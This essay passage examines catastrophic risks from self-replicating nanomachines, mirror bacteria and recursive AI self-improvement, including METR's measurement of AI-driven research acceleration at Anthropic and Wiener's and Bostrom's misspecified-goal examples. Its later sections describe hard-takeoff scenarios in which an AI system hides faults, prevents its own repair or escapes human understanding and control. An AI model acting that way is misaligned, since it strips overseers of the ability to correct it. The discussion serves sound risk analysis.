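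The supply of materials could also limit how fast replicators copy themselves. Living things are about 23 percent carbon by weight, which suits machines built mainly of diamond-like carbon. But the designs Freitas examined also contain 4 to 8 percent sulphur, and living matter contains only about 0.2 percent. Waiting for enough sulphur could make each copy take up to 41 times as long, though a designer might avoid this shortage by choosing other elements. Freitas considered simple machines that consume only a few materials the more serious near-term risk, since they would not need to break down every kind of organism. His example is a replicator that eats tyre rubber and the tar in asphalt, because vehicles would carry it along its own food supply.

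Energy limits where replicators can operate. Ordinary rock contains far too little usable energy to run them. A square metre of vegetated land holds about ten times as much chemical energy as it receives from a full day of sunshine, so replicators would use plants and animals as both raw material and fuel.

Freitas considered waste heat a tighter limit than any of these. Following Drexler, he assumed that the machines would give off about 100 megajoules per kilogram converted. All life on Earth weighs about 5 trillion tonnes, so converting it would release about 5 × 10²³ joules. The planet can shed extra heat only by warming up and radiating more into space. In his simplified model, 4°C of warming lets the Earth radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more than it receives from the Sun. At that rate, shedding the heat would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months.

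The faster the replicators work, the hotter the Earth gets. The table gives the shortest time their final doubling, which converts the remaining half of the biosphere, could take without raising the average surface temperature above a given level. The model ignores greenhouse gases, so it starts from about 8°C, cooler than the real Earth.

| Average surface temperature | Final doubling at 100 megajoules per kg | Final doubling at 0.1 megajoules per kg |
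|---|---|---|
| 12°C | about 20 months | about 14 hours |
| 27°C | about 4 months | about 3 hours |
| 100°C | about 12 days | about 17 minutes |

The often-repeated figure of 20 months is therefore the time replicators would take if they caused only just enough warming for climate scientists of 2000 to notice at once, rather than a physical minimum. Replicators that gave off heat without restraint could finish in weeks, limited only when the water in their food began to boil. Freitas knew of no design as efficient as the right-hand column requires. He argues that replicators can be fast or inconspicuous but not both, and that people who notice them in time can stop them.

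Very slow replicators would instead have to outpace the regrowth of plants. Freitas estimated that this would require removing between 0.4 and 10 percent of the world's living matter every year.

### How reassuring are these limits?

In *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), Hal Finney, a participant in online nanotechnology discussions at the time, had several concerns about Freitas's paper but thanked him for bringing numbers to a debate full of generalities. Other readers criticized the heat calculation. McCluskey pointed out that replicators can kill an organism without converting it. They might turn 10 percent of the local living matter into new machines and store the rest for later, which would let the destruction spread about ten times faster for the same heat, taking two months instead of twenty. He argued that the limit should depend on the least energy needed to disable living things, which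 nobody had calculated.

Heat could also hamper the defenders. In *Re: Homework* (2001), a mailing-list exchange, Yudkowsky observed that attacking machines can release any amount of heat, while machines defending a leaf must not produce enough to set it on fire. The reply was that most such calculations were premature. Freitas had already offered a partial answer by arguing that catching or breaking a replicator should take much less energy than the replicator uses to copy itself.

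Freitas's figures are least reassuring for "gray dust", a replicator that floats in the air, runs on sunlight and builds itself from carbon dioxide, water vapour and nitrogen. If such machines were already spread around the world, they could block out the Sun in about two days. Instruments that measure sunlight would detect a 1 percent dimming only three and a half hours before the sky went dark, though better dust monitors might give a longer warning. Once the sky was dark, the machines would shade one another and stop multiplying exponentially. Freitas calculated that a fleet of defensive nanorobots with fine nets could then sweep the whole atmosphere in about a day, but the fleet would have to be in place already, with 88 kilograms of machines at each of a million launch sites.

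Freitas concluded that all the scenarios he examined appear to permit early detection. This is reassuring only if constant surveillance and defensive nanotechnology as advanced as the attacker's are in place before the first dangerous replicator arrives. His paper is more persuasive about accidents. A machine that can forage, digest many kinds of tissue and copy itself would need a long and deliberate design effort, so he thought it highly unlikely to arise by chance. Joy, in contrast, had written that gray goo could come from a simple laboratory accident.

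### Building without free-living replicators

By 2004 Drexler was arguing that nobody had a good reason to build a machine that could replicate itself in the wild. *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which he wrote with Chris Phoenix, argued that systems that don't replicate themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to do molecular manufacturing. Drexler (2004) made the same argument to a general audience in *You have been 'grey gooed'*. A replicator in the wild has to carry its own chemical plant, power supply, computer and blueprint, while a factory can provide all of these for an arm bolted down inside it. Drexler still thought runaway replicators were possible under the laws of physics, but they were beyond the tools of the time and had no part in development plans.

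Production can still grow very quickly under this approach, since machines in a factory can build more machines, but they depend on people for supplies. Freitas and Merkle describe another of Drexler's designs, in which replicators sit in a bath of special chemicals and can multiply only while the supply lasts. If one escaped, it would be like a car in a forest, surrounded by energy it could not use.

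Phoenix and Drexler's argument suggests that gray goo is much less likely to arise from an industrial accident. It is less reassuring about sabotage, because someone who wants a free-living replicator will not care that a factory would be more efficient. Drexler complained that fear of gray goo had diverted attention from more serious issues, including strategic competition over nanotechnology.

Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnologist who later wrote the book on replicators with Freitas, had proposed another way to keep the machines dependent. In his *broadcast architecture*, the replicators carry no instructions for copying themselves. A central computer transmits each step, for example as an electrical or acoustic signal, and all the machines within range carry it out. Freitas traces the idea to Merkle (1995), in *Self Replicating Systems and Low Cost Manufacturing*. According to Freitas and Merkle,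 the machines can be smaller and simpler, their operators can quickly switch them to a new product, and the design is "inherently safe" because a machine that drifts out of range no longer receives instructions.

In *Promise and Peril* (2000), his reply to Joy, Kurzweil suggested that replicators should have to obtain their codes from a secure central server. He thought this could make nanotechnology safer than biotechnology, because nobody can impose such a scheme on living things. Freitas and Merkle, however, note that a cell's nucleus already broadcasts chemical messages to as many as ten million ribosomes, the structures that build proteins. The two claims are compatible, because although a ribosome cannot build proteins without messages, a bacterium or a human cell carries its own instructions and copies them whenever it divides.

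The scheme shifts the danger from the machines to the server. Anyone who stole the codes, or sent false ones that the machines accepted, would control every replicator within range. As with Phoenix and Drexler's factories, an attacker who designs a new machine can also put the instructions back inside it. Kurzweil therefore combined the scheme with other measures, including a narrow ban on replicators that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

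### Shields that could turn on what they protect

To defend against a determined attacker, Drexler proposed an *active shield*, a population of defensive nanomachines that would patrol the environment and destroy dangerous replicators, much as an immune system destroys germs. Joy thought the shield would be as dangerous as the replicators. Immune systems sometimes attack their own bodies, and he argued that nothing could prevent a shield from similarly attacking the biosphere.

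He extended the objection to every GNR technology. As a precedent, he cited the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. The writer Arthur C. Clarke had dismissed the idea of shielding the whole country as nonsense. Clarke suspected that a total defence might be possible in a century or so, but only with technology that would also produce weapons far worse than missiles.

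Freitas's proposals remove part of the danger Joy described. His defensive machines ideally do not replicate, so a faulty one cannot multiply. He also thought defenders would have three advantages while an attacker's machines were still multiplying: defenders can build their forces in advance, they don't have to replicate while fighting, and breaking a complicated machine takes fewer resources than building one. Once the attacker's machines stop replicating and start destroying, only the advance preparation remains fully effective.

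The scale of the preparation strengthens Joy's objection. Freitas calculated that defenders would need about 10²¹ nanorobots to inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. The nanorobots would occupy only about 1,000 cubic metres and use about 0.1 percent of the power humanity generated at the time. But they would also enter every living thing on the planet, able to tell friend from foe and act on that judgment. A mistaken judgment or a stolen command code would have worldwide effects even if the nanorobots never replicated. Shields that only observe, such as the infrared satellites Freitas also recommended, avoid this problem because they have no weapons to misdirect.

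### The computer-virus comparison

Kurzweil did not think Joy was exaggerating what replicators might do, and wrote that he often defended Joy against people who called the scenarios impossible. But he rejected the conclusion that defence could not work, and used the computer virus as his test case.

When computer viruses first appeared, people feared that they would grow sophisticated enough to destroy the networks they infected. Instead, programmers developed detection software and repairs that kept pace fairly well. Kurzweil estimated, without giving a calculation, that the damage was "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit people get from computers and networks.

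Joy, who had worked on computer networks for much of his career, had already drawn the opposite lesson. He wrote that copying in a network can at worst disable the network, whereas copying in the physical world could do physical damage. Kurzweil replied that this difference strengthened his own case. He argued that because computer viruses rarely kill anyone, more people are willing to release them and everyone else is fairly relaxed about defence. He expected a far more intense response to something lethal.

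More effort helps only if people can apply it in time. Antivirus software has mostly improved by trial and error. After a new virus infects some machines, analysts study it and everyone else receives a fix. Owners of the infected machines can wipe them and restore their files, but a gray goo outbreak might leave nobody to learn from it. An average loss of less than a thousandth is also very weak evidence about the worst possible case. For example, a town's small yearly losses to fire don't show how much a single fire could destroy.

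Evidence from 2026 casts doubt on even the original comparison. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). AI was making advanced hacking skills cheaper and available to more people, much as Joy had predicted for GNR. The signatories also thought that AI was helping defenders repair weaknesses that had built up over years, and that quick action could make the digital world much more secure. The same week, OpenAI acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

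Much of computer security relies on cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep messages secret and prove who sent them. In July, researchers using the model Claude Mythos Preview found a significant weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand future quantum computers, and a new attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither result affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

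In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public, and the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography are unaffected because they rely on different mathematics. Both companies told the US government and are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods.

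Much of this supports Kurzweil. The people who found the flaws wanted to fix them and warned the authorities before any known attack, and a replacement was ready. In that sense the immune system, which included AI, worked.

But the replacement was ready because cryptographers had spent years preparing for a different threat, quantum computers. Without that work, defenders would have known about the flaw but had no replacement. Programmers can usually repair a faulty program in days, but flawed shared mathematics affects everyone who uses it and takes months or years to replace. Two companies also found weaknesses independently within months, so others may well find them too. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research.

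None of these findings involves a self-replicating program, so we can't use them to estimate how fast an outbreak would spread. They do show that a defence can look sound for decades and then need replacing within months, which matters for any plan to control replicators through a secure server. The comparison with living things is limited, because nobody can replace a population's immune system the way a company can switch to new cryptography by the middle of next year.

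### Mirror bacteria

As of December 2026, nobody has built a molecular assembler, let alone one that could survive in the wild, so gray goo remains a theoretical calculation. Joy thought the key breakthrough was quite likely within 20 years, while Kurzweil put nanotechnological replicators at least one decade away and probably more than two.

Since 2024, the most serious warnings about a new kind of replicator have come from biology. Many of life's molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things on Earth build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and most of their key sugars are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would reverse this. In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create one without convincing evidence that it would be safe. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should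 avoid creating it* notes that several of them had considered making such organisms a long-term scientific goal but changed their minds after studying the risks.

Immune systems, and many of the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check, identify their targets partly by molecular shape, so they might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of the usual ones. Such a bacterium could then cause severe infections in people, animals and plants, and persist in the environment with few natural enemies.

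A mirror bacterium is a more modest and more plausible replicator than Drexler's omnivorous machine. Ordinary bacteria already feed themselves and multiply in the wild, whereas nobody has shown that a diamond-like nanomachine could do either. A mirror bacterium could do terrible harm without converting the biosphere, so Freitas's heat limit offers little protection. Food would limit it more, because many nutrients would have the wrong handedness for it.

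Nobody has ever observed a mirror organism, so it is uncertain how dangerous one would be. British government science advisers noted that a reversed structure might help a bacterium avoid immune defences but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report from kz24.news. The same report describes a July 2026 strategy from the research organisation RAND that aims to prevent anyone in the world from creating mirror life, on the grounds that correcting mistakes afterwards, as is usually done, might be too late.

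Mirror bacteria also test Joy's claim that knowledge alone would be enough. In 2024 the scientists judged that making one was at least a decade away and would require major technical advances and large investment. On that estimate, small groups could not do it in the near future. But these requirements apply only to the first one. After that, the bacterium would copy itself, and a small group that could not build one might need only a single sample.

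The scientists have time to act, which Joy feared nobody would have. Measures under discussion include screening orders for synthetic genetic material and limiting work aimed at whole mirror organisms, while still allowing useful mirror molecules, some of which may become long-lasting drugs. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports that researchers may also now have a way to detect mirror life. Detection would help most if it led to containment while the organism was still in one place. A bacterium established in soil and water would be much harder to remove than a computer virus, because nobody can wipe an ecosystem and restore it from a backup.

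## Could machines improve themselves faster than people can respond?

An AI system that does AI research could produce a more capable successor, which would do the next round of research faster. If this recursive self-improvement kept accelerating, people might have only months or days to notice a fault and fix it. Whether it would keep accelerating depends mostly on how much harder each discovery makes the next one.

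### Good's argument

I. J. Good described the loop in a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), six years before his better-known paper on it. He imagined people having the first good enough machine design a better one, and eventually handing all the problems of science and technology over to machines. He thought the result might be utopia or the extermination of humanity, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

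Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, set out the argument in a few steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
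5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Step 3 holds up fairly well. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is much better than people at building machines, it should be able to build something better than itself. But Good compares the machine with any single person, and building a modern AI system takes a large team and a lot of equipment. A machine could be more capable than each member of the team but less capable than the whole team, although many copies of it might at least match the team.

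Step 4 is weaker. Even if improvement is always possible, the argument gives no reason to expect large improvements or short gaps between them. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, an endless series of them would add up to only twice the first. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise in *The Singularity* (2010). His proportionality thesis is that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If it is true, a machine 10 percent better than its designers can build a successor about 10 percent better again, and the gains compound. Chalmers expected the step from slightly superhuman to vastly superhuman machines to happen within decades, so the intelligence explosion he described could be slow enough for people to follow.

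The proviso in step 5 is hard to meet because people would rely on the machine to explain how to control it, but could trust the explanation only if they already had enough control to get an honest one. Good nevertheless opened the paper by stating that human survival depended on building such a machine early. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that Good had changed his mind by 1998, when he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction" because international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by the machines.

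### Hard and soft takeoff

Vinge thought the first superhuman machine would probably come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who had been adjusting it, and asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" later. Writers now call a rise from human-level to far superhuman AI a *hard takeoff* if it happens too fast for people to correct errors, and a *soft takeoff* if they have time to.

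A developer who finds a fault in an AI model today can withdraw the model, work out what went wrong and train a replacement. This takes weeks or months, and it works because the faulty model is not much more capable than the one before it. In a hard takeoff, the developer would have tested only far weaker systems. The first serious fault might appear in a system that could hide it or prevent its repair, and nobody would get a second attempt.

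Whether a takeoff leaves enough time to respond also depends on who has to respond. A six-month takeoff would be over before most legislatures could pass a law, but a company that monitored its systems closely and could stop a training run within an hour would have many chances to intervene. A developer can therefore make the same technical progress less dangerous by preparing to act quickly.

### The growth equation

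The simplest model of self-improvement treats an AI system's capability as a single number, *x*, and assumes that AI does all the research on its successors:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*^*p*

The left-hand side is the speed of improvement. The exponent *p* determines how strongly that speed depends on current capability. The table starts from *x* = 1 and gives time in years.

| Years from the start | *x* if *p* = 0.5 | *x* if *p* = 1 | *x* if *p* = 1.5 |
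|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

If *p* is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes about eight months. If *p* is 0.5, the first doubling takes about 10 months, the second 14 and the third 20. If *p* is 1.5, the first three doublings take about 7, 5 and 3.5 months, and later ones shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

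No real quantity becomes infinite, so the last entry only means that the equation must stop being true before then, when the system runs out of chips, electricity or things to discover. But that could happen very late. With *p* at 1.5, capability is 400 times its starting value about five weeks before the two-year mark. The early figures give little warning, because the three columns are still almost the same after six months.

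The dispute over an intelligence explosion is therefore largely about *p*, the returns to research effort. More capable AI does more research, which raises *p*, but the easy discoveries run out first, which lowers it.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson separate the two effects in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They use a quantity called *r*, the number of times AI software doubles in capability or efficiency when the total research done on it doubles once. If AI does all the research, and does it in proportion to *x*, then

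*p* = 2 − 1/*r*

The three columns of the table correspond to an *r* of two-thirds, 1 and 2. Discoveries get harder to make in all three cases, but research effort grows quickly enough to make up for it when *r* is above 1.

### Are new ideas getting too hard to find?

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that diminishing returns make sustained acceleration unlikely. He cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

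This shows that ideas in chip design got harder to find, but not that *r* was below 1. Research effort increased 18-fold, or about four doublings, while transistor density doubled about 20 times over the same four decades or so, which makes *r* roughly 5. If chips had been able to do this research themselves, such returns would have been more than enough for an explosion. Returns in AI software might be much lower, though, and the chip industry's success also depended on progress in other fields.

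Thorstad makes another argument, which this calculation does not address. In several fields, including chess, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly steady gains in performance. So even if *x* explodes when measured as computing efficiency, the ability to make discoveries or outwit people may grow much more slowly. But steady gains were still enough for machines to surpass every human chess player.

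In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves responded to Kurzweil's claim that technological progress speeds up exponentially, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. They described a *complexity brake*, in which scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories the deeper they go into a natural system. They argued that human-level AI would require a detailed understanding of human thought, and that brain research was not producing one at an exponential rate.

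AI developers have largely avoided this obstacle by training large neural networks on data, without first having a theory of how people think. The resulting systems can write software and prove theorems, so the argument that human-level performance has to wait for brain science now looks weak. The complexity brake could still slow later progress if further improvement required developers to understand systems that nobody designed by hand.

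Chalmers also considered diminishing returns, but doubted that they would apply early on. He pointed out that small differences in people's abilities can lead to very large differences in what they design. Alan Turing, for example, helped invent the computer, while most people invent nothing important. A 10 percent gain in ability might therefore lead to a successor that was more than 10 percent better. But very few people have achieved what Turing did, and he built on other people's work, so the comparison is a reason to take a high *p* seriously, not a measurement of *p*.

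### What if the rest of the economy cannot keep up?

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, pointed out in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014) that self-improving superhuman organisations already exist. Thousands of engineers at Intel used computers to design faster chips, which went into faster computers that helped them design the next generation. This loop ran for decades without a hard takeoff.

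Intel's loop always included people, however, and they did not get faster. If computers do 90 percent of a job and people do the other 10 percent at their old speed, even infinitely fast computers can only make the whole job ten times faster. Naam's example is therefore good evidence about partial automation, which is the stage AI companies are still at, but much weaker evidence about what happens when machines take over the last human tasks.

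The nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall argued in *Engineering Utopia* (2008) that many accounts of an overnight takeoff are circular, because they assume that the machine has superhuman abilities before it starts improving itself. A new AI that tried to improve its chips, software and power supply by itself would be competing with whole industries that were also improving. It would do better to specialise in one thing and buy the rest, which would tie its progress to everyone else's. The philosopher Max More had similarly argued in *Singularity Meets Economy* (1998) that even a superintelligence would need people and organisations to turn its ideas into physical changes, which would take years.

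Hall and More have a strong case where progress needs new factories or machinery. In *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg describe a situation where progress might not need them. If computers become powerful enough to run human-level AI long before anyone works out how to program it, then once someone does, there will already be enough hardware to run a very large number of copies, or to run them much faster than human thought. On this view, a long wait for the software makes the takeoff more abrupt, because hardware keeps accumulating in the meantime.

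Eth and Davidson ask whether better software alone could sustain an intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips. They conclude that it could, since past improvements in AI algorithms suggest that the feedback from AI improving AI might outweigh diminishing returns. They consider two obstacles, which are that training a new system from scratch takes months and that testing ideas takes a lot of computing power. They think there may be ways around both, such as using each gain in efficiency to shorten the next training run.

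The need for experiments is the more serious obstacle. Suppose that discoveries depend equally on research labour and on computing power for experiments, and that the computing power is fixed. Four times as much labour then produces only twice as much research. In the growth equation this lowers *p* by 0.5, so *r* would have to be above 2 instead of 1 for growth to accelerate. More efficient software would offset part of this loss by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. Nobody knows how much it would offset, and whether software improvements alone can cause explosive growth depends heavily on the answer.

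### What METR measured inside Anthropic

Few direct measurements bore on these arguments until November 2026. By then, Anthropic was handing a growing share of AI development to its own models. In *When AI builds itself*, the company reserves the term recursive self-improvement for the endpoint of this process, a system that can design and develop its successor without human help. Anthropic says it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

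METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models and to data on computing power, headcount and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The main published measurement comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index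 have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that the earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have understated their abilities, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR also warned, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the index favours tasks with easily checked results and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both would make the speed-up look bigger than it is.

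AI progress can also speed up without self-improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Human researchers could produce such a jump with one good technique. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration. Its guess is perhaps 80 percent, which it describes as very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

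Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, though it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests. Chan and Huamani's article of the same title reports that METR's own team had some disagreements about the evidence.

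Still, the finding should be taken seriously, because METR had little to gain from exaggerating and, as Zvi notes, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI risk researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### The threshold in Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about itself days later. Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement, known as an S-1, that describes its business and risks. In *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met a threshold in its safety policy for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated.

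Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for automated research, which Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic reaches the threshold if it builds a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it does not think it is close to doing. The company also reaches it by observing or expecting two years' worth of progress in one year, compared with the pace before AI contributed much. In that case, automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

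Anthropic used the second route and based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind or how much faster it expected them to make its research. As evidence about *p*, the filing is a well-informed company's forecast, and most of the reasons for it are secret.

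It is also uncertain when the threshold is crossed. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

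### Does a doubled rate mean that *p* is above 1?

A doubling in the benchmark index's rate of increase as AI gets more capable looks at first like the start of an intelligence explosion. Suppose that a steady rise on the index corresponds to steady percentage growth in *x*. In the growth equation, the percentage growth rate is *x*^(*p*−1), which stays constant if *p* is 1 and rises with *x* only if *p* is greater than 1.

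But the equation assumes that AI has been doing all the research from the start, and at Anthropic it has not. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. A company that goes from hardly using AI in research to using it everywhere can get a large boost from the change itself, whatever *p* is. Little can be learned from the boost alone. Suppose, for example, that AI doubles the speed of research once, so that d*x*/d*t* = 2*x*^*p*. The table compares the percentage growth rate after the boost with the rate just before it.

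| Time after the boost | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.3 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 9 months | 1.1 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 12 months | back to the old rate | 2 times | infinite |

All three cases begin with the same doubling but differ afterward. METR's data cover too little time, with too wide a margin of error, to show which case is closest. The equation also leaves out the growing supplies of chips and staff in real research, which could keep the rate up even with a low *p*.

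In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much faster researchers must be working. She reasons that capability depends on both training computing power and algorithms, so if better algorithms alone doubled the overall rate of progress, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, researchers must work four to nine times as fast to produce that improvement. Because the easier discoveries are now running out sooner, she arrives at a speed-up of perhaps ten times.

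In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at up to 12 times. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Staff put little effort into their answers, and one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

Cotra fears that such gains will compound, with faster research producing better AI, which speeds up research again. A naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But her calculation also gives a reason to doubt this. If researchers are working ten times as fast and progress has only doubled, experiments and harder problems are absorbing most of the extra effort. AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace of progress.

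METR looked for limits that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, including shortages of data, computing power and new algorithms, and found no evidence of significant ones. It was not confident in this finding because its view of the possible limits changed several times during the assessment. The evidence for a *p* above 1 would be better if the rate doubled a second time in less time than the first doubling took, without a matching increase in chips. It would also matter if AI did more research on its own, since the growth equation describes a loop without people. METR saw some signs that such research would increase.

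METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked forecasters how likely the rate of AI progress would be to more than triple if AI matched top human researchers. The 2026 estimate reaches that level only at the top of its range. A doubled rate fits two years of progress into one, which is still far slower than Vinge's month or two, so most people would call this a soft takeoff so far.

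### Why a soft takeoff can still end badly

The value of *p* affects how quickly AI becomes far superhuman more than whether it does. After ten years, the growth equation gives an *x* of about 22,000 if *p* is 1, and 36 if *p* is 0.5. If a machine with 36 times today's capability would be dangerous to people who could not control it, slower growth only delays the danger.

The extra time helps only if people find out soon enough what is happening, and benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind them is finished. According to Zinner, Anthropic admitted in a version of the S-1 filed on 2 November that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. Anthropic had the best access to the data, so a government that relied on published results would find out even later.

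Growth compounds, so doubling its rate also leaves slow institutions much more than twice as far behind. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic has warned investors of a similar problem within the company, where AI could speed up development so much that staff can't build and test safety measures in time.

People can also see a problem and still not act on it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the AI industry in September 2026 to slow the improvement of its models, while METR staff were at Anthropic measuring how much the company's own progress had sped up. Anthropic's safety policy recommends stricter measures for the industry than the company says it can commit to alone. A developer that pauses to fix a fault risks falling behind one that does not, and a slow takeoff gives more competitors time to catch up.

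Some errors also get harder to correct the longer they last. As AI does more of the research, fewer people may understand how the newest systems were developed. Anthropic warned in the filing that it might "lose visibility across certain processes", which could become difficult for anyone to understand and control. This could become dangerous gradually, with each new system only slightly harder to understand than the last. Staff might have good reasons to accept each one, until they depended on AI to check the AI and could no longer tell whether the checks worked.

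## How could a superintelligent machine cause a catastrophe nobody intended?

People who can no longer check a machine's work have to hope that it is pursuing the right goal. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He rejected the common reassurance that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, noting that checkers programs that learned from past games could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. People could in principle work out how such a machine reached its decisions, but perhaps only long after it had acted on them.

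### The purpose put into the machine

Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner might go bankrupt with a stock of bottles nobody will buy before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have stopped production at any time but didn't know it was necessary. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient with healthy muscles can't stand up because the brain no longer receives signals about the body's position.

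Norbert Wiener thought that learning machines might one day decide when to launch a nuclear attack. They would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country. Wiener concluded that before people start a machine they cannot interrupt, they need to be certain that its purpose is the one "which we really desire".

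A superintelligent machine could cause an unintended catastrophe only if it were given the wrong purpose and people couldn't step in before the damage was done. A bottle factory owner who visits the warehouse every Friday loses at most a week's bottles, however badly the factory is programmed.

In Bostrom's example, a machine turns the solar system into a calculator because of a mistake he describes as promoting a subgoal to a supergoal. A supergoal is something wanted for its own sake, and a subgoal is a step towards it. Someone who asks for the solution to a mathematical problem usually wants it for a further reason, such as designing a bridge, and would drop the request if finding the answer meant killing people. If the solution is the machine's supergoal, the machine has no other goal that would lead it to stop. It keeps adding matter to its computer because a bigger computer is more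 likely to find the answer.

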